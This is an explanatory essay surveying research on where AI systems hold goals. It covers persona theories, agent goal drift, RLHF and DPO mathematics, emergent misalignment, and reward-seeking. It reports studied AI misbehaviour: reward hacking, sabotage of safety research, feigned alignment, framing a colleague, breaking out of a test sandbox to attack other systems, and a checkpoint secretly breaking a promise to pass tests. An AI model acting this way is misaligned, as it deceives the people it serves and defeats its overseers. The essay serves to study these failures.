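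Later chess models receive the rating as an input, so nobody has to edit their activations to change how well they play. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), the players' ratings are simply extra tokens in the game's text. Maia-2, another predictor of human moves, takes ratings as a separate input. (Its successor, Maia-3, is the most accurate predictor of this kind, according to *Matilda* (2026).)

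Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, asked whether Maia-2 loses knowledge when its input sets it to play like a beginner. They collected more than a million positions where it blundered at the lowest rating but found the best move at higher ones. They then used probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, in its activations. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating.

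The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's activations into moves. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. So even when the network was imitating a beginner, its activations usually contained the information needed for a much better move.

They trained a separate last layer for each concept, and each one lost much of its benefit on positions involving other concepts, so the results don't show a switch between "imitate a beginner" and "play the best move". The rating also enters Maia-2 in earlier layers, so a successful edit to the last layer doesn't show that the original difference arises there.

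AlphaZero's policy head is trained with nearly the same formula as a language model. The term −*π* · log *p* in its loss would become next-token prediction if *π* put all its weight on the move a human played. But *π* comes from a search that favours winning, so a network trained to match it learns moves that tend to win.

A language model can learn from search too. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes Queen, a model that its developers repeatedly trained on the results of search. Over seven rounds, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697. The goal a chess-move predictor plays toward therefore depends heavily on who or what chose the moves it learned to predict.

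### Simulated characters

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed thinking of a language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra. On this view, goals belong to the characters. A model that writes a scene between a thief and a detective has to represent what each of them wants, but it doesn't need to have either goal itself.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied this to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A developer can turn a pretrained model into a simple chatbot by giving it the start of a script in which a helpful assistant talks with a user. The model continues the assistant's lines because that is the most likely way for such a script to continue.

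They also argue that the model doesn't settle on one character from the start. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it in twenty questions. The user gives up, and the chatbot says the answer is "a teapot". The chatbot never chose an object, so if the user has it generate that reply again, it might say "a vase", which fits all its earlier answers equally well. In the same way, a conversation usually leaves many possible characters open, and each new line rules some out.

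Shanahan and colleagues, writing mainly about models before fine-tuning, conclude that the simulator has no goals of its own, not even simulated ones. They also concede that the distinction between an agent that acts for itself and one that only plays such a role starts to look moot once the model playing the role can send emails.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who all work at Anthropic, extend this view to finished assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. In their account, people using Claude are mostly interacting with this character, and its traits, including its goals, explain most of what the system does.

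Some of their evidence comes from odd behaviour that no one had a reason to train. They gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued it with "making paperclips". That is a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal, so the model probably took it from stories about AI. In another experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on written descriptions of an assistant called Pangolin that answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

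Marks and colleagues also cite surprising effects of fine-tuning, such as models that express malice on other subjects after learning to write insecure code. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) supports the same view with evidence from inside networks. It found that probes could read emotions as accurately from models before fine-tuning as after it.

The theory explains much of this evidence only after the fact, and it isn't always clear what it would have ruled out. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so someone might have used the same theory to predict a careless assistant. Marks and colleagues would presumably reply that the training examples looked deliberate.

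They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they describe several alternatives.

| View | What pursues goals |
|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the simulated characters. The network runs them and has no goals. |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple learned mechanism that picks which character appears. |
| Actor | A second human-like character that plays the Assistant, perhaps for its own ends. |
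| Author or narrative | An implied author, or the direction of the story that the Assistant is in. |
| Shoggoth | The network itself, with alien goals. The Assistant is a mask. |

On the router view, an overseer who studies only one character could be misled. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate Alice, who knows the results and lies about them. Or it might usually simulate Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In that case neither character lies, because Bob is telling the truth and Alice is never asked, but the system still doesn't reveal the results it has learned.

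Marks and colleagues report two observations that count against the extreme views. In one, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats outside the usual chat format, and it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. A network with strong goals of its own would presumably have shown some sign of them there.

In the other experiment, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide whether it got a harmless probability problem or a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model then continued the user's message from the point where the user was about to announce the result. It wrote "heads", which meant the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the model before fine-tuning usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

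The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected a line that wasn't the Assistant's, which wouldn't happen if the network were only predicting coin flips. The network may have preferences of its own, it may predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may affect how it portrays other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations show which explanation is right.

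Marks and colleagues also note that networks like AlphaZero learn to pursue goals from a random start, with no characters to draw on. Long reinforcement learning might therefore give a language model goals that don't belong to any persona. They had not noticed their theory predicting behaviour less accurately in 2025, when developers greatly increased training after pretraining, but they think that could happen.

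### The prompt as a place for goals

Developers usually turn a language model into an agent by writing a system prompt, a block of text that comes before the conversation and describes the agent's role and goal. The user then adds a request. As the agent works, the results of its actions, including any web pages or files it opens, are added to the same text.

These instructions can conflict, so developers train models to follow an order of priority called an instruction hierarchy. The system prompt normally outranks the user, and the user outranks text that the agent merely reads. The goal may be in the prompt, but the tendency to treat some text as a goal and to rank one goal above another is in the weights. Claude's response to the poem request outside the chat format shows what can happen when nothing triggers that tendency.

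A prompted goal is easy to read and edit, but it may not last. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a simulated investment firm to test whether an agent keeps such a goal. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, though none directly told it to change.

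The researchers measured goal drift by comparing each agent's investments with and without this pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable companies without the pressure and 60% with it scored 0.2. When the system prompt just stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more emphatic prompt greatly reduced the drift.

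Pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into assistants. For example, an email about helping pension funds was more effective than a blunt demand. This suggests that goals in the weights were competing with the one in the prompt.

In a harder test, the system prompt instructed the agent to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested correctly after the switch in all 240 runs, including some with a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 steps. Agents were also more likely to keep wrong shares they already owned than to buy new ones.

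Arike and colleagues conclude that agents drift mainly by continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. To test whether agents drifted because the system prompt was too far back in the text, they replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies.

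We would expect this from a system that began as a text predictor. Thirty quarters of buying oil shares are good evidence of what this investor will do next, and they can outweigh a sentence at the top of the text in the model's prediction.

### Newer agents inherit drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with models from 2025, such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These agents showed almost no drift under the original pressure. But when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, many continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the investment tests.

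Some of the agents seemed to know the right goal but didn't fully act on it. After a change of goal, they put new money into the right companies but didn't sell the old shares, although the system prompt included an instruction to use the whole budget.

Menon and colleagues also rewrote the system prompt halfway through a run, changing the goal from profit to emissions but keeping the record of the agent's earlier actions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched to the new goal. An edit to the prompt that works well at the start of a task can therefore fail in the middle of one.

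Models with a strong instruction hierarchy do not always resist drift best. One test put a goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message directly after it. The two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models consistently followed the user. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt next most often after the GPT-5 models, although it was among the models most prone to inheriting drift. Choosing correctly between two conflicting instructions therefore appears to be a different skill from sticking with one of them against a long record of contrary behaviour.

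The setting also matters. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first, most of the newer models recovered after taking over from a drifting agent. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue was easier than managing investments.

### When the goal leaves the text

In all of these tests, the system prompt stayed in the agent's input. On longer tasks, the text may no longer fit, so the software around the model replaces earlier parts with a summary. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 project constraints in an 88-turn conversation and had a model summarise it repeatedly. Of the constraints, 91% survived after one summary, 62% after two, and 46% after three.

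*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, distinguishes this kind of change from a gradual loss of accuracy. An agent that has lost a constraint may carry out the remaining instructions perfectly, so a person would notice the loss only by remembering the original instructions.

Text that an agent reads while working can also give it a new goal. Emails and web pages may contain instructions from people the agent doesn't work for, and if the model follows them, it pursues an outsider's goal instead of the user's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The instruction hierarchy should prevent it, but the model has to learn that hierarchy, and it has to tell instructions from information within a single stream of tokens.

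Written text can't give MuZero a new goal, even if its owner writes it. A sign on the screen reading "coins are now worth −1" would not change the goal, because nothing in training taught the network to treat a sign as an instruction. A misleading image might still make the reward head predict a coin that isn't there, much as the adversary's rings made KataGo's value head misjudge a position.

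## What does fine-tuning write into the weights?

A pretrained model can continue a text in the voice of a patient teacher or a con artist. Developers fine-tune it to make some continuations much more likely, and every method for doing this needs some standard for a good answer. That standard is normally not used after training ends. What remains from fine-tuning is the changes to the model's weights, which can affect far more than the answers the standard covered.

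### Three methods

Supervised fine-tuning applies the next-token loss from pretraining to a smaller set of example conversations, in which people or other models wrote the assistant's lines. Those lines reflect some idea of what makes an answer good, but the loss measures only how well the model predicts the words.

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so developers also train on preferences. People, or an AI model following written rules, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number *r* that fits these choices:

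*P*(answer 1 preferred) = exp(*r*₁) / [exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)]

An answer with a reward of 1 should beat one with a reward of 0 about 73% of the time. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

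According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the reward model also helps train a value function. RLHF therefore has counterparts to all three of MuZero's heads. But MuZero's search uses the reward and value heads during play, while a chatbot needs only its policy to write text.

On some tasks a program can check the answer, so developers don't need a reward model. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained models this way on coding problems. The model wrote a program, and a sealed-off computer ran it against a set of tests. Passing the tests counted four times as much towards the reward as formatting the reasoning correctly.

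| Method | What holds the standard during training | What the finished model keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The example answers | A tendency to write similar answers |
| Training on preferences | The reward model, or the recorded comparisons | A tendency to write the kind of answer that judges preferred |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The tests or other grader | A tendency to use whatever methods passed |

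Rewriting the reward model or the tests after training would not change how the finished language model behaves. Likewise, a trained MuZero would not change if someone rewrote the game's scoring code. But MuZero, unlike the language model, has a labelled output that predicts rewards. A developer could give the whole system an editable run-time objective by keeping the reward model and using it to choose among several drafts, but the language model alone has no such objective.

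### A reward weighed against old habits

Reward models are least reliable on answers unlike those they learned from. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, so that training tries to maximise

average *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π_new ‖ π_old)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how much one policy differs from another:

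KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) × log [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)]

It is zero when the two policies are identical. The order matters, because the average uses the probabilities of the policy that comes first, which here is the new one. The best possible policy under this objective is

π_new(*y* | *x*) = π_old(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the new policy is proportional to the old one times exp(*r*/β).

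Suppose a model answers a customer's complaint bluntly with probability 0.9 and politely with probability 0.1, and the reward is 0 for the blunt answer and 1 for the polite one. At β = 0.5, the polite answer's probability is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, which gives 0.74. Dividing 0.9 and 0.74 by their sum gives final probabilities of 0.55 for the blunt answer and 0.45 for the polite one. At β = 0.2, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148.

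| | Blunt answer | Polite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 |
| New probability at β = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| New probability at β = 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

At β = 0.5, the perfectly trained model is still more likely to give the blunt answer, which earned no reward. Its probabilities now combine its original tendencies with the effect of the reward, so someone who saw only its replies might conclude that the reward favoured bluntness, or that the model had started at 0.55 and the reward had made no difference.

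Answers that the old model almost never gave also stay rare. If an answer had a one-in-a-million chance and a reward of 1, and every other answer had a reward of 0, training at β = 0.2 would ideally raise its chance only to about one in 6,700. Real training only approximates this result. Some developers use very small penalties. Golechha and colleagues tried values of β from 0.02 down to 0, and a value of 0 removes the pull towards the old model altogether.

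### Reading a reward back out

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β × log [π_new(*y* | *x*) / π_old(*y* | *x*)] + β × log *Z*(*x*)

The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. In the example with β = 0.5, the first term is 0.75 for the polite answer and −0.25 for the blunt one. The difference is 1, the same as the difference between the original rewards.

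Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to do without a reward model. It calls the first term the implicit reward, *r̂*, and trains the language model directly on the recorded comparisons with the loss

*L* = −log σ(*r̂*(preferred answer) − *r̂*(rejected answer))

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's probability for the preferred answer rises, relative to the old model, by more than its probability for the rejected one. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF.

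Computing the implicit reward takes both policies and β. Someone who had both policies but guessed β = 0.2 instead of 0.5 would get a reward difference of 0.4 instead of 1. The deployed system runs only the new policy, so it does not compute this reward before it answers, even though the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

An engineer can also compute an implicit reward when nobody intended one. If a developer accidentally fine-tuned a model on shopping lists, the same formula would assign shopping lists a high reward. The implicit reward describes how behaviour has changed, so it belongs with the behavioural objective. An engineer can calculate it from outside the network but can't find it in the network and edit it.

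### AlphaZero makes a similar trade at every move

AlphaZero's search also balances a score against an older policy. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that its visit counts approximate the policy π that maximises

Σ π(*a*) × *Q*(*a*) − λ × KL(*P* ‖ π)

*Q* is the search's estimate of each action's value, *P* is the policy prior and λ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is

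π(*a*) = λ × *P*(*a*) / (α − *Q*(*a*))

where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. The KL term runs in the opposite direction from the one in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning uses KL(new ‖ old), while the search uses KL(old ‖ new), so its average uses the probabilities of the prior. As the search's probability for a move that the prior favours approaches zero, this penalty grows without limit, whereas the fine-tuning penalty stays finite. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1, values of 0 and 1 and a penalty strength of 0.2, the search would still give the first move 0.18, compared with 0.06 in fine-tuning.

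The penalty also weakens as the search runs. For these two moves, with MuZero's usual constant of 1.25, λ is about 0.17 after 50 simulations and 0.04 after 800. If the value estimates stayed the same, the first move's share would fall from 15% to 4%. Grill and colleagues also built a version that uses the exact solution instead of visit counts, and it beat the original, especially when the search was short.

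The penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose to MuZero's prior. He et al. found that the prior keeps the search among actions whose results MuZero's model can predict. The RLHF penalty keeps answers close to the kind that the reward model can score.

But AlphaZero repeats the calculation for every position, with fresh value estimates. A language model's developers make the trade-off during training, and the weights store the result. If they later decided that politeness should count against an answer, the model would stay polite until someone retrained it or changed its prompt. The model may weigh options in the text it writes before answering, but it doesn't use *r* or β to do so. The closest match in AlphaZero is the policy head, whose weights store the results of past searches.

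### A narrow lesson that spreads

The formula treats each prompt separately, so a reward for polite replies to complaints should have no effect on poems. But real training changes weights that all prompts share, so it can also change the answers to prompts that nobody scored.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security holes and no warning about them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, for instance that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, the rate of malicious answers rose from 0% to about 20%, and the later GPT-4.1 reached about 50%. The researchers, who first reported the effect in February 2025, called it emergent misalignment. The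 rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that it was only 6% on a larger set of 48.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the answers as well as to their content. They also produced the effect by training on number sequences from a model they had told to be evil. These sequences often contained numbers such as 666.

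The insecure-code model's misbehaviour differs from goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent reliably ran to the end of the level, while the insecure-code model might praise Nazis in one answer and give dangerous advice in the next. Betley and colleagues describe this misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal.

### Learning to cheat on tests

Reinforcement learning can teach an assistant bad behaviour by accident, even when nobody plans to train it on sabotaged code. One example is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. A coding model might make its program quit before the tests run, so that none fails.

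MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that models that learned such tricks went on to misbehave much more widely. The models' misbehaviour included sabotaging safety research, reasoning about harmful goals and pretending to share their developers' aims (summarised in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026).

Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models of four sizes. Most learned to cheat, even when instructed not to, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. One model did this in 65% of attempts, though its average rate of misconduct over all the tests was 12.8%. Jose and Stastny saw a clearer increase in wider misconduct in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 103 coding problems with faulty tests.

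In an earlier experiment, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI also trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it gave no malicious answers on their main test. This suggests that training a model to cheat can make it dishonest in other ways without making it as cartoonishly malicious as the insecure-code models.

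### Does training select a worse character?

Marks and colleagues explain these results with their persona selection model. Someone who hides security holes in a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious character.

The OpenAI researchers found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They broke its activations into about 2.1 million simpler features and looked for those that had become more active after training on bad advice. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The researchers could also distinguish every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one by how active this feature was.

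Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also produced emergent misalignment. A grader's score contains far less information than a written example, so the researchers suspect that training amplified something already in the model. A "bad boy" persona appeared in some of these models' reasoning.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

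Alternatively, the spread may be only a by-product of training. The weights that help a model give bad medical advice may also affect unrelated answers, with no bad character involved. Nadaf tested this on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before any harmful training, Nadaf gave the model identical answers, preceded by a description of either a reckless or a careful speaker, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences were similar in four unrelated subjects.

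Nadaf then removed this pattern from the activations throughout training on bad advice. The model gave malicious answers to 0% of unrelated questions, compared with 27.7% without the edit and 27.5% when Nadaf removed a random pattern of the same size. Adding the pattern to the untouched model produced malicious answers up to 45.4% of the time. So the pattern existed before the harmful training and can cause malicious answers.

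However, the model from which Nadaf removed the pattern also failed to learn the bad advice itself. The edit may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, in which case the result doesn't show how the narrow lesson spreads. Removing the pattern from an already misaligned model eliminated only about 36% of the malicious answers. Nadaf also found that models trained on insecure code were no more malicious than models trained on the same code with an educational explanation, which is not what the persona account predicts.

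*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training wears away the earlier safety training, and tendencies from before it return. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw just as much misalignment after supervised training in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Betley and colleagues also saw misalignment in a model that had not been fine-tuned before it was trained on insecure code.

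Training may also damage the model's ability to keep its characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave less stable answers when playing the same persona repeatedly. This damage could occur alongside a shift towards worse characters. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) suggests that another cause is training a model to give answers that contradict its beliefs.

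Some results are difficult to explain with the persona account. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes models that became misaligned after training on number sequences from a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It is hard to see how the remaining numbers could indicate the character of the model that produced them.

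In another awkward case, from Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*) trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. In simulated tests, the model attacked other organisations' computers to steal an answer key. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, although a generally malicious character should have behaved badly then too. A character that cares only about its score would fit better, but this is also an explanation after the fact. Separate tests are needed to show whether such a model is really pursuing its grader's score.

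*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is. It found no stable internal sign of it and suggests that some of the behaviour comes from surface features of the training data and the choice of tests. Persona features are still the explanation with the best causal evidence in the models where researchers have steered them, but they probably don't explain every case.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

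Inoculation prompting uses the finding that training a model on insecure code does less harm when the user in the training data asks for that code. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added requests for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, such as an instruction to hard-code a solution that passes the tests. In four settings, models tested without those requests showed less of the unwanted behaviour and had still learned most of the intended skill.

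On the persona account, this works because a model that cheats on request is being obedient, which doesn't suggest anything bad about the Assistant. Wichers and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the request leaves the model with less to learn. When a cheating token has a low probability, training makes large updates to raise it. If the request has already raised the probability to 90%, the token adds only about 0.1 to the loss.

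In support of this, prompts that made the original model cheat more also tended to protect it better. But some prompts protected a pretrained model even though they hadn't made it cheat, which the simpler explanation doesn't predict. Both explanations may be partly right.

If the effect depends on what cheating means to the model, changing its beliefs about cheating beforehand might also protect it. *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* proposes teaching models that an otherwise good AI might exploit faulty rewards. Jose and Stastny tested a similar idea by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged in a debate.

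But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for a model not trained on the documents. Among models not trained on the documents, inoculation prompts kept scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical opinions did lead the cheating models to express those opinions later. Jose and Stastny conclude that it is easier to add a new association than to override an old one. Their result also shows that a model can state a belief that doesn't control what it learns next.

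Inoculation has limits too. Developers need to know in advance what behaviour to ask for. Wichers and colleagues found that the technique sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful requests, and Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in their open models. According to *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, complex traits need more specific prompts. The misbehaviour may also remain in the weights. *Knowingly Wrong* cites experiments in which inoculated models passed general tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training.

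## Does reinforcement learning make a language model pursue its grader?

In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning need not produce a system that pursues reward. Reward changes a network's weights, but a network can act in ways that earn reward without containing anything that refers to reward. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer, which suggests that they were pursuing a high score, but Turner's argument implies that they may not have been.

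One of Turner's examples, which Betley (2026) repeats in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, is a machine that picks up trash. It might contain a simple rule that makes the arm grab when a trash detector is active near the centre of the camera image. When a grab earns reward, training strengthens the rule. But the rule responds to trash, so the machine would keep grabbing trash after someone switched the reward off.

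The same applies to a language model. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at a task, the grader scores them, and the training program subtracts the average score from each score. If the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the words in the two successful attempts more likely and the words in the other two less likely. The score sets the direction and size of the change to the weights, and the model never has to read or predict it. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, points out that in the extreme case a model could memorise a good action for every training task.

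People who expect models to pursue their graders can accept all of this. Training might strengthen the habit of working out what the grader checks and then doing that. A language model learns about unit tests and reward models during pretraining, while the trash machine would have to develop the idea of a grader from scratch. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) argues that this habit scores well in many different environments, so further reinforcement learning should make models more likely to discover it and rely on it.

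Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model more reward-seeking the more its actions depend on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A "belief" here is information in the model that affects what it does. The definition covers models that pursue approval for its own sake and models that pursue it to avoid being retrained. It also allows a model to be reward-seeking on coding tasks but not in ordinary chat.

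### Why ordinary behaviour can't settle the question

A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what its grader rewards give the same answers whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Langosco and colleagues had a similar problem with CoinRun, which they reduced by moving the coin in some training levels. There is no equivalent fix here, because the grader's verdict is the reward, so no training task can penalise a model for predicting that verdict correctly. More varied tasks and better tests only change which verdicts a reward-seeking model has to predict.

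Some models reveal in their written reasoning that they are trying to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues give an example from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model openly decided to ignore the user. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and chose their final action to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. So in some transcripts they must have acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it.

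A capable model may recognise the test if we simply tell it in its prompt what the grader wants and see whether it obeys. In one transcript, a model sided with users against the grader because it reasoned that graders would reward this. Anyone who saw only the answer would have counted it as evidence against reward-seeking.

### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the belief into the model's weights. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that all treat some invented fact as true. They then fine-tuned the model under study to predict this text. One document is a video script about graders favouring list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python. Another is the transcript of a staff meeting at which OpenAI's leadership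 insists on double quotation marks. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models respond, because the model under study might simply imitate the behaviour described.

The first version of the experiment, which changed one preference at a time, failed. The researchers tried it on a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. The model learned from the documents that EU law required list comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and so used list comprehensions. A model whose only goal was to help users could make the same kind of inference from what its grader rewards.

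Their solution was to create two copies of the model with opposite beliefs. In one copy, the grader wants list comprehensions and users want ordinary loops. In the other, users want comprehensions and the grader wants loops. If *R* is the share of programs that contain a feature *f*, the measure is

gap = logit *R*(grader wants *f*, users don't) − logit *R*(users want *f*, grader doesn't)

where logit *R* = log [*R* / (1 − *R*)]. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. Log odds keep the measure useful near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 90% adds 2.2, and a rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.4.

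To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed how often the grader-pleasing version used comprehensions on short Python tasks by 81 percentage points. In nearly every comparison, the method correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please. But on three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader's preferences.

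The researchers blame that version's training, not the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and this tendency weakened as they made the training data more varied. Their explanation seems plausible, but it means a small positive gap for a single model is weak evidence. A change in the gap between two versions of the same model is stronger evidence.

### The o3 checkpoints

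The main experiment makes that kind of comparison. The researchers used four checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at different stages, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of four authorities, and two directions. The fourth authority was EU law, included as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code.

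Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favored the grader more than earlier ones did, whether it conflicted with users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between those three authorities changed much less. If later checkpoints had only learned the documents better, those gaps should have grown too. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but on two of the four main sets of tasks it was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

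Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can't complete its coding task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards task completion and a leadership that demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands task completion.

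| How often the model broke its promise | Believing the grader rewards task completion | Believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

In log odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it kept its word. It made the promise, broke it without telling the user, and described this in its reasoning as "explicit deception".

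The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at about the 87% rate before it saw the documents about task completion, so those documents didn't teach it to. The belief that honesty would be rewarded did change its behaviour. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below where it started, perhaps because all of them discuss honesty at length.

In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Again, the late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, while the early checkpoint's behaviour depended on this only slightly.

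### How far the result extends

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. With this training, gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards whichever the grader preferred, comprehensions or loops, rose from 33 percentage points to 86, while Kimi K2.5's rose from 2 to 15. Training a model to cheat therefore seems to make it more reward-seeking, but by very different amounts in different models.

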